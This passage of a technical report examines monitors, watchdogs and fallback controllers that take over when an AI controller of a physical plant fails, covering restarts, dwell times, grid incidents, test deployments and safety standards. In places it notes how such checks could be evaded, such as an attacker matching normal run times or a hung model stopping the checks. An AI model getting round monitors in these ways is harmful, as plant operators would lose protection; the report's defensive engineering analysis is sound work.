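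A restart is riskier when the fallback runs on the same computer, because the restart stops the fallback too. *Software Fault Tolerance for Cyber-Physical Systems via Full System Restart* (Jagtap, Abdi and colleagues, 2018) shows how to keep the plant safe during the restart. In each control cycle, a small program sends the chosen command and resets a hardware watchdog, but only if the monitor and the fallback have both finished for that cycle. Otherwise the watchdog restarts the whole computer from read-only storage, while the actuators hold the last command.

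Let c be the length of a control cycle and r the restart time. The monitor accepts a command from the untrusted controller only if, with that command held constant:

- after time c, the plant is in a region where the fallback can keep it safe, including through another restart;
- after time c + r, the plant is also in that region;
- the plant stays within its safety limits throughout.

The first condition covers a normal cycle, and the other two cover a fault followed by a restart. Suppose the tank's computer has a 1-second cycle and takes 30 seconds to restart. At full inflow, the level could rise by 31 × 0.02 = 0.62 m before the fallback acted. If the valve finishes closing by itself once commanded, the monitor can allow full inflow only up to a level of 2.94 − 0.62 = 2.32 m. A 0.25-second restart would raise that limit to about 2.91 m.

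Jagtap and colleagues cut their computer's restart time from seconds to under 250 milliseconds by loading only what the control programs needed. They tested the design on a simulated pendulum and a laboratory helicopter rig, each with a 50-millisecond cycle. They injected faults such as wrong commands, a task that held a lock too long and a frozen operating system. The pendulum and helicopter stayed safe in these tests, and the systems recovered.

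The pendulum's untrusted controller was a simple formula, and a large neural network would take much longer to load. On a fast plant, a long restart can leave no region that meets the conditions. The researchers propose starting the fallback first, on one core, while the rest of the computer loads. The design also assumes that the computer does not fail again before the fallback has acted, and that no fault changes the fallback's logic.

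If a controller restarts only after a crash, a fault that corrupts it without crashing it can leave it running indefinitely. *A Timing-Based Framework for Designing Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems under Safety Constraint* (2022) notes this problem and that scheduled restarts limit how long a corrupted controller stays in charge. Abdi, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems*, calculate how long it can safely do so. After each restart, the computer disconnects its external interfaces while the fallback controls the plant. It then sets a separate hardware timer for the next restart. The timer can be set only once per restart, so an attacker cannot postpone the next one.

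The chosen interval must be short enough for the fallback to recover the plant even if an attacker sends the worst possible commands until the restart is complete. For the tank, with a restart time of 10 seconds, this gives

longest interval = (2.94 m − present level) ÷ 0.02 m/s − 10 s

At a level of 1.94 m, the interval is 40 seconds. If the plant is too close to its limit for any interval to be safe, the fallback stays in control until there is enough margin.

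| | Helicopter rig | Simulated warehouse heating |
|---|---|---|
| Longest safe interval | 1.23 s | 6,235 s |
| Restart time | 0.39 s | 10 s (assumed) |
| Share of time the main controller is available | 64.3% | 99.9% |

Scheduled restarts are practical for slow plants but less practical for fast ones. If critical programs share the computer, engineers must also include the restart in the timing analysis. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) extends response-time calculations to cover the restart and the work repeated after it.

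### Conditions for returning to AI control

A restarted AI controller should not regain control just because it sends a fresh command. If the fallback takes over and returns control under the same condition, control of a plant near the limit can switch back and forth continually. *Hysteresis* prevents this by making the condition for return stricter. In the tank example, the fallback could take over at 2.82 m and return control only below 2.62 m. The level would then need at least 10 seconds to reach the takeover limit again. *Reinforcement Learning-based Optimal Control and Software Rejuvenation* (2023) applies the same principle to a drone, which leaves its secure mode only after its position and motion meet a condition for full recovery.

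The AI controller also has to show that it is working normally again. Lee and colleagues would return control only once the model's resource use is back within its declared bounds. An idle model can pass that test, so the controller should first run in *shadow mode*, where it receives live measurements and calculates commands that the plant does not follow. The monitor can then check each command's timing, age and limits over a minimum healthy period.

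A controller that issues ten commands a second issues 6,000 in ten minutes. By the 3/n rule, even if none of them misses its deadline, the true miss rate could still be 0.05%, or 432 misses a day. The evidence is weaker if delays come in bursts or the load later rises. Shadow mode also does not test how the plant would respond to the commands.

The control signal should also not jump when control returns to the AI. *A decentralized scalable approach to voltage control of DC islanded microgrids* (2015) recommends waiting to switch until the incoming controller's signal is close to the active controller's. A returning AI controller can wait for this, unlike a fallback taking over after a failure.

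A limit on automatic returns prevents an AI controller that keeps failing from repeatedly regaining control. The system might allow one automatic return and then lock the controller out until an operator approves another. The operator needs to know why the controller failed and whether the cause is still present, because approval without that information only adds a delay. Automatic return is easier to justify after a brief network interruption than after an unexplained crash or a software update.

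### How switching can make a plant unstable

Two controllers can each stabilise a plant and still make it unstable if they alternate too quickly. Suppose a plant has two deviations from its target, x and y, and each controller changes them once per cycle:

- Controller A sets the new x to 2y and the new y to 0.
- Controller B sets the new x to 0 and the new y to 2x.

Either controller alone removes every deviation within two cycles. If they alternate, the deviations grow.

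| Cycle | A alone: x, y | A and B alternating: x, y |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 (A) |
| 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 4 (B) |
| 3 | 0, 0 | 8, 0 (A) |
| 4 | 0, 0 | 0, 16 (B) |

Each controller temporarily enlarges one deviation before removing it, but control switches just before the removal. If each controller stayed in charge for at least two cycles, both deviations would reach zero. This problem can still occur with bumpless transfer. *Instability in the Simplest Class of Continuous Switched Linear Systems* examines it in systems whose rate of change does not jump at the switch.

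The minimum time between switches is called the *dwell time*. Suppose that, under either controller, a deviation after t seconds is at most K × e^(−λt) times its starting size, where K is the largest temporary growth and λ the rate of decay. Each period of length T then shrinks the deviation if

K × e^(−λT) < 1, or T > ln K ÷ λ

With K = 4 and λ = 0.1 per second, the dwell time has to exceed 13.9 seconds. This simple bound is often longer than necessary, and *Stability of bimodal planar linear switched systems* (2021) derives tighter ones for plants with two variables. *ISS of Switched Systems under Dwell-Time Conditions* (Tanwani, 2022) describes an *average dwell time*, which allows a few quick switches as long as the average time between switches is long enough.

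A dwell time must never delay a takeover by the fallback. Engineers can apply it only to the return to AI control, by keeping the fallback in charge for a minimum time. The AI period before the takeover may then be very short and can multiply a deviation by up to K, so the minimum becomes 2 × ln K ÷ λ, or 27.7 seconds in the example. This calculation assumes that the AI controller is stable, which may be unproven, so a dwell time does not replace the monitor.

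### When the fallback fails too

A fallback adds little protection against a *common-cause failure*, in which the cause of the AI controller's failure also disables the fallback. Suppose an AI controller fails ten times a year and its fallback fails in one of every 1,000 takeovers. If these failures are independent, both fail together about once in 100 years. If 2% of the AI controller's failures have a cause that also disables the fallback, both fail together about once in five years. Reducing the fallback's independent failures would barely change that result.

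Shared sensors are an obvious source of such failures. Abdi and colleagues state that their safety guarantee does not hold if an attacker can jam the sensors, because the fallback then acts on false measurements too. A second sensor of a different type, such as a float switch beside an ultrasonic level meter, helps. Shared power and clocks are a less obvious source. Jagtap and colleagues warn that a fault on one highly privileged core can disrupt the power and clock settings of a whole chip.

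If both controllers run the same software, an input that triggers a bug can make both fail at once. *Systemization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of resilient control systems, describes a backup that receives each input after a short delay. If an input crashes the main controller, the system can detect the crash before the backup processes that input. The backup works with older data, so the plant has to tolerate the delay. A half-second delay would cause an error of at most 1 cm in the tank's level but would be far too long for grid protection. A fallback written separately, with simpler code, doesn't need the delay.

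A fallback can also lose its readiness through disuse. Its valve may stick, or its settings may no longer match a plant that has changed since. If such faults occur at random once in ten years and only a test reveals them, the fallback is unavailable for about

fault rate × time between tests ÷ 2

of the time. Yearly tests give 5%, and monthly tests give 0.4%. A useful test lets the fallback control the plant for a while, because a check of its software would not find a stuck valve. Operators need similar practice if manual control is part of the plan. The better the AI controller works, the fewer chances they have to run the plant themselves, so the plant has to schedule drills.

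### The alarm servers in the 2003 blackout

The utility FirstEnergy lost both the main alarm server and its backup at its Ohio control room before the North American blackout of 14 August 2003. Its control software collected grid measurements and alerted operators to changes. According to the official investigation, the alarm program stalled shortly after 14:14 while processing an event. New data filled the program's input buffer, but nothing warned the operators that the alarms had stopped.

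At 14:41 the main server failed, and the system automatically moved its programs to a backup. The alarm program moved over in its stalled state, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. With both servers down, operators' screens took up to 59 seconds to refresh, instead of the usual 1 to 3. Some charts kept scrolling while showing only the last valid measurement.

Technicians restarted the main server by 15:08, and its diagnostics showed that all expected programs were running. The alarms were still frozen, but the technicians did not check with the control room. After the blackout, the utility and the software's supplier concluded that only a complete restart of the system (a cold reboot) would have fixed the fault.

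Between 15:05 and 15:41, three major transmission lines failed after touching trees. A neighbouring utility had called at 14:32 to report that one of them had briefly tripped, but the operator dismissed the report because FirstEnergy's own system showed no alarm. The alarm failure left operators unaware of a worsening situation in which they might have acted, although it did not cause the lines to fail.

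The case did not involve an AI controller, but it shows that a backup can inherit a fault when it takes over a program's running state, and that a list of running programs is poor evidence that a system has recovered. A fallback controller should therefore take its starting values from the plant, as in bumpless transfer, and not from the failed program's memory. After a restart, a test alarm or test input would show whether the function itself works.

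### When many sites fall back at once

A fallback that is safe at one site can cause trouble when hundreds of sites use it at once. On 10 July 2024, about 1,500 megawatts (MW) of data-centre load in Virginia dropped off the grid within moments. NERC's *Incident Review* traces the loss to a failed component on one transmission line.

The line's protection repeatedly tried to restore service, and the fault caused six voltage dips in 82 seconds. Each lasted at most 66 milliseconds, and the protection cleared every fault correctly. But many data centres had a control that switched the site to backup power after three dips within a minute and kept it there until somebody reconnected it by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW of load then disconnected from the grid for hours.

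The grid's frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 hertz and its voltage to 7% above normal. Neither rise was dangerous, but operators had to switch off equipment that supported the voltage. The counting rule resembles the attempt limit recommended above for AI controllers, and both require human approval. The rule protected each data centre's equipment, but the sites disconnected at the same time because they had similar settings and were exposed to the same dips.

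A larger event followed on 22 July 2026. PJM, the region's grid operator, reports that a fault on another line led data centres drawing 2,970 MW to switch to backup power. This fallback triggered a second one, because the drop in load raised the voltage and caused another 1,099 MW to leave the grid. Total load on PJM's grid fell by about 3,800 MW, and operators needed nine minutes to bring the imbalance back within limits.

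One remedy is *ride-through*, which requires equipment to stay connected during brief disturbances. PJM expects mandatory ride-through rules for data centres in 2027. NERC also recommends that grid operators agree on how fast large sites may reconnect, because a sudden return could unbalance the grid again.

Germany found a similar weakness in its solar installations before it caused an accident. Until 2011, the inverters connecting these installations to the grid had to switch off when the frequency reached 50.2 hertz. *Grid-related ancillary services*, a page from the German economics ministry (BMWi), says that about 9 gigawatts could have shut down at once on a sunny day. The European grid held reserves for a loss of 3 gigawatts.

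*Study on the 50.2Hz Problem* (2011), a summary by FNN, the German technical body for electricity networks, proposed two kinds of solution. Some inverters would reduce their output gradually as the frequency rose and reconnect only after it had fallen to 50.05 hertz. One version also required a 60-second wait before reconnection. Other inverters would still switch off abruptly, but at thresholds that differed by inverter type. If 9 gigawatts switched off in equal steps between 50.2 and 51.5 hertz, each rise of 0.1 hertz would remove only about 0.7 gigawatts.

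FNN estimated that correcting the settings on about 315,000 installations would take three years and cost €65 million to €175 million, mainly because most inverters needed a visit. According to pv magazine, about 200,000 had been corrected by August 2014. The ministry also identified a similar problem at 49.5 hertz, where 27 gigawatts of wind, biomass and other plants could disconnect. ENTSO-E's *Dispersed Generation Impact on Continental Europe Region Security* describes newer rules that keep generators connected between 47.5 and 51.5 hertz. Clean Energy Wire reports that gradual reduction has been mandatory for solar inverters across Europe since 2018 and has already helped stabilise the frequency.

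The data centres' switching and the inverters' shutdown rule show that identical settings can turn one disturbance into a simultaneous response larger than grid operators expect. AI controllers could share a trigger in the same way if many sites use the same model, cloud service or update. Neither case involved AI controllers, so the cases provide no evidence of how often such controllers would fail together.

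Suppose 200 pumping stations each draw 0.5 MW more under their fallback than under AI control. If a faulty update stops all the AI controllers at once, demand jumps by 100 MW. Installing updates on a few stations at a time would limit the jump. Stations could also hold their last command for different periods before switching to the fallback, as long as each meets its timing condition. If the stations then returned to AI control at random times within half an hour, demand would fall by about 3.3 MW a minute on average, rather than by 100 MW at once.

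## Tests and deployments of complete systems

In *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* (2026; preprint 2025), Nesti, Salamini and colleagues ran a neural network, a monitor and a fallback together on one chip. They used the design to balance a pendulum and steer a small rover.

### A pendulum on a shared chip

The pendulum is mounted on the end of a rotating arm, and a motor moves the arm to keep the pendulum upright. A hypervisor divides the chip's four processor cores between two operating systems. Linux runs the neural network on three cores, and a small real-time system runs the monitor and the fallback on the fourth. Only the real-time system can access the sensors and the motor, so every command from the network has to pass through it.

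Every 4 milliseconds, the trusted side measures the pendulum, sends the result to Linux and reads the network's latest command from a one-message slot. Every 2 milliseconds, the monitor checks whether the pendulum is inside an ellipsoid of recoverable states and whether the slot holds a fresh message. The fallback, a simple linear formula, takes over if the pendulum leaves the ellipsoid or the messages stop. The network regains control only when the pendulum's score, which is 1 at the ellipsoid's edge, falls below 0.1.

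In the published test, a strong push disturbed the pendulum, and the network's commands drove it further toward instability. The monitor switched to the fallback, which steadied the pendulum, and the network then resumed control. The researchers also timed 10,000 cycles.

| Step | Fastest | Slowest |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the sensors | 0.8 µs | 2.4 µs |
| Reading the network's command | 1.7 µs | 3.2 µs |
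| Checking the pendulum's state | 0.2 µs | 0.4 µs |
| Choosing the controller | 0.1 µs | 3.1 µs |
| Sending the state to Linux | 1.7 µs | 3.7 µs |
| Full round trip through the network | 289 µs | 3,976 µs |

The slowest times of the trusted steps add up to about 13 microseconds, less than 1% of the interval between two checks.

The slowest round trip took 3.976 milliseconds, leaving only 24 microseconds, or 0.6% of the control period. No measured cycle was late, but at 250 cycles a second, the 10,000 cycles cover only 40 seconds of operation. By the 3/n rule, up to 0.03% of cycles could still be late, or about 270 an hour, and more if the Linux side became busier.

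The slowest round trip took almost 14 times as long as the fastest. Delays in Linux and in the exchange between the two systems are more likely causes than the network's arithmetic, because a network with only 769 parameters does too little computation to account for the difference.

A late command should not topple the pendulum, because the monitor would notice the missing message and switch to the fallback. The thin margin is therefore more likely to cause needless takeovers than a fall. This conclusion rests only on the design, however. Nesti and colleagues list safe handling of missed deadlines among their architecture's benefits, but they report no test in which they stopped or slowed the network.

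They also acknowledge that the monitor checks only the pendulum's present state, although a guarantee requires predicting the next one. They left out the prediction because computing time was tight and the ellipsoid is much smaller than the true recoverable region. They never saw a failure from this omission in their experiments. In simulations that varied the pendulum's properties by 5%, they found no state on the ellipsoid's edge from which the fallback could not recover.

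The ellipsoid's small size is a reasonable basis for thinking that failures are unlikely. The argument from computing time is weaker, because a one-step prediction with a linear model needs about as much arithmetic as the state check, which took at most 0.4 microseconds. A simple prediction would probably have fitted in the time available.

### A rover with a speed limiter

The rover drove a corridor course of about 20 metres with two turns, navigating by lidar, which measures distances with laser light. New lidar data arrived every 100 milliseconds, which set the control period. Both sides of the chip ran Linux, each on two cores, but the trusted side had no internet connection.

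The fallback here is a speed limiter. As the rover approaches an obstacle, it passes through three zones. The limiter caps its speed at 1.5 metres a second in the first zone and 1 metre a second in the second, and stops it in the third. After a stop, a person has to approve the return to the network. The researchers tested three situations:

- **Full speed toward a wall.** A constant command replaced the network's output and drove the rover at close to its top speed of 3 metres a second. The limiter slowed it in steps and prevented a collision.
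- **A sudden obstacle.** Somebody threw a cardboard box in front of the moving rover, and the limiter ordered a stop within 100 milliseconds.
- **A simulated attack.** A signal from outside doubled the network's output, which raised its maximum speed from 1 to 2 metres a second. The rover swerved more, and the limiter slowed it in the bends and near the walls. It reached the end without an emergency stop.

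The 100 milliseconds in the second test is the time until the stop command, not until the rover stops. At 1 metre a second, the rover travels 10 centimetres in that time and then needs more distance to brake.

The simulated attack shows that the limiter can correct commands that are too fast. It shows little about isolation, because the researchers had built the multiplier into the network's program. They did not try to break out of the Linux partition, flood the link between the two sides or slow the trusted side through the shared memory. The hypervisor can partition the cache and reserve memory bandwidth, but these tests did not stress either protection.

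Nesti and colleagues kept the zones at the rover's sides small because larger ones would have caused many needless stops in a corridor only 2 metres wide. They considered this safe because the network could not command a speed above 1 metre a second, but the attack removed that limit. One successful run at up to 2 metres a second is not enough to show that the side zones are large enough at that speed.

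In all 3,000 timed runs, the rover's trusted program finished within 100 milliseconds, including the wait for the network's answer. As with the pendulum, the researchers report no test in which the network answered late or not at all. Three of the seven researchers are employees, shareholders or board members of Accelerat, which makes the hypervisor. Tests by an independent group would therefore be valuable.

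### Monitors in separate hardware

A hypervisor leaves both controllers dependent on the same chip. An older design, System-Level Simplex, removed much of that dependence by putting the monitor and the fallback on separate hardware, so that both could keep working if the main computer's operating system or processor failed (Bak, Chivukula and colleagues, 2009, *The system-level simplex architecture for improved real-time embedded system safety*). The earliest Simplex designs ran the main controller, the monitor and the fallback as programs on one computer.

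The researchers built the design for an inverted pendulum and a cardiac pacemaker. On the pendulum, the design withstood faults they injected into the main controller's software and into the operating system. The study predates most of today's AI controllers, but the result is relevant to them because an operating-system crash stops a neural network too. Bak's thesis from the same year, *Industrial Application of the System-Level Simplex Architecture for Real-Time Embedded System Safety* (2009), applied the design to an industrial case. Bak used model checking, an automated search through a system's possible states, to verify the switching logic and then generated the hardware from it.

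*S3A* (Mohan, Bak and colleagues, 2012) added an execution-time check to this design to detect malicious code. The main computer signals the start and end of each control calculation to a separate programmable chip. If the run time is not between 4.6 and 5.7 microseconds, the chip switches to its own fallback controller. This check resembles a window watchdog, but with limits about a microsecond apart.

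The researchers imitated an attack by adding a loop of extra arithmetic to the controller. A single pass through the loop pushed the run time outside the accepted range. The chip can detect this within 5.7 microseconds. In a separate test, they sent the motor its maximum voltage in the most dangerous direction, and a monitor that watched only the pendulum's state needed 100 milliseconds to react. The state check is still needed as a backup because an attacker who matched the normal run time would escape the timing check.

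Such narrow limits suit only very predictable code. Mohan and colleagues turned off interrupts during the calculation and shut down a neighbouring core. Even so, the first runs after a start took about 6.4 microseconds, and delays on the connection to the chip sometimes made later runs much longer. Either would cause a false alarm under these limits. Limits for the neural network on Nesti's pendulum would have to allow round trips from 0.29 to 3.98 milliseconds, which would give an attacker ample time to run other code unnoticed.

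*An Approach to Cost-Efficient Fault Tolerance* reports how long a complete takeover lasts, which the pendulum and rover studies do not, but its prototype had no AI. The prototype had a 4-millisecond cycle and two control units, each able to take over basic functions from the other. Within 5 milliseconds, it could detect that one unit had failed, start the fallback on the other and restore its stored values. That total covers the detection, decision and switching times in the condition for a timely takeover. The prototype restored only 256 bits of stored values, so the figure would not apply to a fallback with a large internal state.

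### A simulated grid that reverts to conventional control

*Generative Autonomous Grid Control* (Shamseldein, July 2026) tested an AI controller on a simulated grid with 48 generators, modelled on the north-eastern United States and neighbouring parts of Canada. The controller is a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. Every 0.1 seconds, it proposes new power levels for the generators based on the previous 3.2 seconds of measurements. According to the paper, learned controllers of this kind are almost absent from real grid control rooms.

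Each proposal then goes through two checks. The first estimates the flow on each transmission line and rejects the proposal if it would overload one. The second treats the whole grid as a single large generator and predicts its frequency for the next second. It rejects the proposal if the frequency would fall to the level at which the grid starts disconnecting customers, or would change too fast. If either check rejects the proposal, conventional automatic generation control sets the power levels for that step.

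Over 22 simulated runs of 40 seconds each, the checks rejected 0.78% of the proposals, or about 69 of 8,800. They rejected every proposal from an earlier version of the model, which proposed absolute power levels instead of changes.

The rejection rate depended heavily on the grid's inertia, which is how strongly its spinning generators resist changes in frequency. Shamseldein trained the model for a grid in which wind turbines had replaced 30% of the conventional generators. The table shows how the model performed when that share changed.

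| Generators replaced | Proposals rejected |
|---|---|
| None | 99.9% |
| 15% | 99.9% |
| 30% | 1.6% |
| 50% | 11.5% |

On the first two grids, the conventional controller handled almost all of the control. That is the purpose of a fallback, but it also means a modest change in the plant can remove nearly all the benefit of the AI controller. Because a grid can appear to run normally while its AI controller contributes nothing, operators should monitor the rejection rate.

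The study is weaker evidence that the fallback could stabilize a disturbed grid. The simulator forces supply and demand to balance at every step, which keeps the frequency close to 60 hertz under any controller. Shamseldein notes that this prevents a meaningful comparison of how quickly the controllers settle a disturbance. The second check models only one generator, so it cannot detect regions of the grid swinging against one another. In tests of line failures, the power-flow software found a solution in only 1 of 20 cases.

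The study did not test timing failures. Generating a proposal and running both checks took about 10 milliseconds on average, well within the 100-millisecond step, but the study reports no worst case. Shamseldein left delayed measurements to future work. The published procedure waits for the model's proposal before running either check, and calls the conventional controller only after a rejection. If the model hung, neither check would run and the conventional controller would not start. A real installation would need to set a deadline for the proposal and treat a missed deadline as a rejection.

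*Synergistic Simplex* describes a rule for self-driving cars. When a learned model proposes an unsafe action, the trusted layer sends it the violated constraint and requests another proposal before overriding the model. The proof shows that, under its assumptions, every action the rule selects is safe, but the rule has a similar gap because it sets no time limit for the second proposal.

### Google's data-centre cooling

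Most public information about systems in commercial use comes from the companies that built or bought them. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018), a company statement, describes how an AI system in Google's cloud controls the cooling of several Google data centres.

Every five minutes, the system collects readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict how possible actions would affect energy use and temperature, and the system chooses the actions that should save the most energy within its safety limits. It discards low-confidence actions and checks the rest against limits set by the operators. The data centre's control system then checks the commands against its own limits before carrying them out.

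If the AI system violates a safety constraint, control passes automatically to what the company calls a neutral state, gradually enough to avoid sudden changes. Operators can switch the cooling from AI control to conventional rules at any time. The second check and the conventional rules are on site, so they should remain available if the cloud connection fails. The company lists constant communication between the cloud and the site among its eight safety mechanisms but does not give a timeout for a lost connection.

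Google reported energy savings of 12% at launch and about 30% after nine months. It had restricted the system to a narrow operating range, accepting smaller savings in exchange for safety. The article describes a sensible design but omits the number of failovers, their causes and how long the fallback was in control, so it does not show how well the fallback works.

*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) describes this system as reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* does not count it as a confirmed case, because the public description would also fit a system that only predicts and optimises. The need for a fallback is the same either way.

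The survey does count the later trials at two commercial sites. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo et al., 2022) names keeping within constraints as one of the main difficulties. According to the survey, the system could guarantee that its own commands stayed within limits but could only predict whether future sensor readings would. A local check on commands therefore cannot replace monitoring the plant itself. The 2024 review lists further uses in buildings, including a system developed by the Canadian telecoms company TELUS and the Vector Institute.

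### A distillation column in Japan

The longest documented use of an AI controller in a chemical plant is at Yokkaichi in Japan, where ENEOS Materials makes butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. The controller, from the automation company Yokogawa, adjusts two valves on a distillation column to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. Conventional control had not done this well, so operators had been adjusting the valves by hand about every 15 minutes.

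All the published figures come from the two companies. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a 2026 article produced with Yokogawa's support, reports a talk by Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials. The companies introduced the controller in stages:

1. They trained the model on a simulator built from plant data, and engineers reviewed its behaviour.
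2. For six months, the model only made recommendations, and operators entered the ones they accepted.
3. From 17 January to 21 February 2022, the model controlled the valves directly.

Yokogawa (2022) announced the 35-day test as a world first. Sakura said that the test involved no manual takeover and produced nothing outside specification. Yokogawa (2023) announced that ENEOS Materials had formally adopted the controller after almost a year of further operation. By 2026 the controller had run for more than four years, including regular maintenance shutdowns, and Sakura reported no model-related problems. The companies say the controller uses about 40% less steam than manual control.

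Fixed rules limit the model's actions. The plant's existing alarms remain active, and its interlocks still automatically block or stop dangerous operations. Operators can switch the model off and return to conventional control. Sakura stressed that the model was never the only safety barrier. The column also changes slowly enough for people to act as a fallback, which they could not do for the pendulum.

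By the 3/n rule, the true rate could have been as high as one takeover every 12 days, even though none occurred in the 35-day test. That result also depended partly on the operators' decisions not to intervene. In interviews for Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff recalled that operators phoned several times during the test to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not expected. The operators left it running, and the test succeeded.

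A long period without takeovers also doesn't show how well a takeover would work. Control Global's article and Yokogawa's interviews describe how to stop the model but don't give a timeout for a missing command, the valves' position in the meantime or any results from fallback drills. After four years of automatic operation, operators may have had little recent practice adjusting the valves by hand.

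### Which faults the tests covered

None of the three tests with a neural network or transformer deliberately silenced, delayed or overloaded the AI controller. Experiments with simpler controllers came closer to testing such faults. The restart tests described earlier included a frozen operating system, and the prototype with two control units handled the failure of one unit.

The missing tests would be easy to add to a laboratory system. On Nesti's pendulum, researchers could pause Linux for 4, 20 and 100 milliseconds, stop the network's program and fill the shared memory with traffic. They could time each takeover and check whether the pendulum stays upright. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 takeovers without a fall would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate under those conditions is below about 0.1%.

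The table covers only experiments, because Google, Yokogawa and ENEOS Materials give no results for individual faults. "Check only" means the design includes a check for the fault but the researchers report no test of it. The entries for System-Level Simplex are less certain, because an operating-system fault can stop, delay or corrupt a controller's output.

| Experiment | Silence | Lateness | Overload | Wrong output | Shared failure | Return to main controller |
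|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum (Nesti and colleagues) | Check only | Check only | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Rover (Nesti and colleagues) | Check only | Check only | No | Yes | No | Speed limits only |
| System-Level Simplex (Bak and colleagues) | Possibly | Possibly | Unclear | Possibly | Operating-system faults | Unclear |
| Pendulum with timing check (Mohan and colleagues) | Check only | Longer run times | No | Yes | No | No |
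| Simulated grid (Shamseldein) | No | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |

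## What standards and regulators require

Assessors have no settled method for certifying a learned model that controls a plant. Part of the difficulty, according to ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence* (TR 5469, 2024), is that it is hard to explain why such a model behaves as it does or to guarantee its performance. A safety argument can avoid this problem by relying only on the monitor and the fallback to keep the plant safe, whatever command the AI controller sends, or fails to send, at any moment. This arrangement, in which non-AI safety functions protect AI-controlled equipment, is one of the three uses TR 5469 covers.

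Engineers then have to show four things about the safeguards:

- No failure of the AI controller can disable, slow or mislead the fallback.
- Detection, switching and the fallback's action fit within the process safety time.
- The watchdog and the monitor detect the faults they are there to detect, as tests with injected faults confirm.
- Nobody can change the AI model, the fallback or their hardware without checking the first three points again.

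Changing a model can affect safety even when the safety case does not rely on it, which is easy to neglect. A new version may use more memory bandwidth and slow a fallback on the same chip, or the fallback may have to take over more often. IEC (2025), a draft on safety-related hardware and systems, requires developers to identify uniquely every item that the safety case depends on, including ready-made components and test tools. They must also authorise and document each modification and make sure that combined versions match.

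### IEC 61508 and its ratings of watchdogs

IEC 61508 is the general functional safety standard for electrical and programmable equipment, and standards for particular industries build on it. It defines four *safety integrity levels* (SILs), from SIL 1, the least demanding, to SIL 4. Each level limits how often a safety function may fail. Operators have to work out from the risk which level a given function needs, because the standard does not specify it.

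The published version of IEC 61508 is the second edition, from 2010. According to IEC (2026), voting on the third edition closed on 13 November 2026, but that edition is still in development. The 61508 Association, an industry group, expects it to be published in early 2027 (*Standards Development*).

IEC 61508 rates watchdogs by *diagnostic coverage*, the share of dangerous failures that automatic checks detect:

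diagnostic coverage = rate of detected dangerous failures ÷ rate of all dangerous failures

The standard treats 60% as low coverage, 90% as medium and 99% as high. *Improving Industrial Functional Safety Compliance with High Performance Supervisory Circuits*, an article from the chip maker Analog Devices, lists the highest rating engineers may claim for three designs. The last column applies those ratings to a computer whose program hangs or runs incorrectly in a dangerous way once in ten years.

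| Design | Highest rating | Undetected failures |
|---|---|---|
| Simple timeout with its own clock | Low (60%) | One in 25 years |
| Window watchdog with its own clock | Medium (90%) | One in 100 years |
| Timing checks combined with checks on the order of steps | High (99%) | One in 1,000 years |

Analog Devices argues that a question-and-answer watchdog adds coverage because it tests whether the processor can still calculate. The company sells such watchdogs, and its article cites no separate rating for them in the standard. According to the article, only fault-injection tests can validate a coverage claim for a design that the standard does not list.

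These ratings cover faults in program execution, not wrong answers from the model, and they mean little if the heartbeat comes from a separate thread.

The 2010 edition also makes some of this credit depend on timing. When a single channel with no spare performs a safety function that is needed often, a check counts only if its interval plus the time to reach a safe state is shorter than the process safety time, or if it runs at least 100 times as often as the function is needed. A watchdog with 99% coverage and a 40-second timeout would get no credit under the first condition for a tank that overflows in 30 seconds.

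### Control and protection under IEC 61511

Chemical plants, refineries and similar sites use IEC 61511, the process industry's version of IEC 61508. The set of documents that IEC (2026) sells still contains the 2016 edition of IEC 61511's main part, with a 2017 amendment.

IEC 61511 distinguishes the *basic process control system*, which runs the plant, from the *safety instrumented system*, which brings it to a safe state when something goes wrong. Unless the control system itself meets the standard, the two must be separate enough that the control system cannot compromise the safety system. If the failure of a valve or sensor could both upset the process and disable the protection against that upset, the two systems may share that device only after an analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable.

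An AI controller belongs on the control side. The fallback may be on either side. A level controller on the plant's ordinary PLC is part of the control system, while an independent device that closes the inlet valve at a fixed level can be part of the safety system. The difference matters because IEC 61511 limits the credit that engineers may give to a control system not built to the standard:

- They may not assume that it fails dangerously less often than 0.00001 times an hour, or about once in 11 years.
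- They may not claim that it reduces a risk by more than a factor of 10 when it acts as a layer of protection.

The safety case must therefore assume that a fallback on an ordinary PLC fails at least once in every ten times the plant needs it, however well it performs in tests. The safety case can assume even that level of reliability only if the fallback is independent of the failure that created the need for it.

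### How often the fallback has to rescue the plant

A *demand* is an event that would lead to an accident unless the protection acts. If the AI controller causes D demands a year and the protection fails on a fraction p of them, then

hazard rate ≈ D × p

The formula assumes that the two fail independently. Causes that disable both controllers at once, discussed in the section on restarts, come on top.

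Suppose a tank's operator can accept one overflow in 5,000 years, or 0.0002 a year, and the AI controller needs rescuing once in ten years. The protection may then fail on at most 0.002 of demands. A fallback on the ordinary PLC counts as 0.1, so a separate shutdown system has to supply the rest:

0.1 demands a year × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.0002 overflows a year

The shutdown system may fail on 2% of the demands that reach it, which is within the range for SIL 1. If the plant relied on only one safety system, that system would have to meet SIL 2.

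IEC 61508 uses the probability of failure on demand only for functions that the plant needs at most once a year. For functions needed more often, it limits the number of dangerous failures per hour. The table shows what a single safety system would have to achieve for the same tank.

| AI controller needs rescuing | Measure | Limit | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 10 years | Failures per demand | 0.002 | SIL 2 |
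| Once in 2 years | Failures per demand | 0.0004 | SIL 3 |
| Once a month | Dangerous failures per hour | 0.000000023 | SIL 3 |

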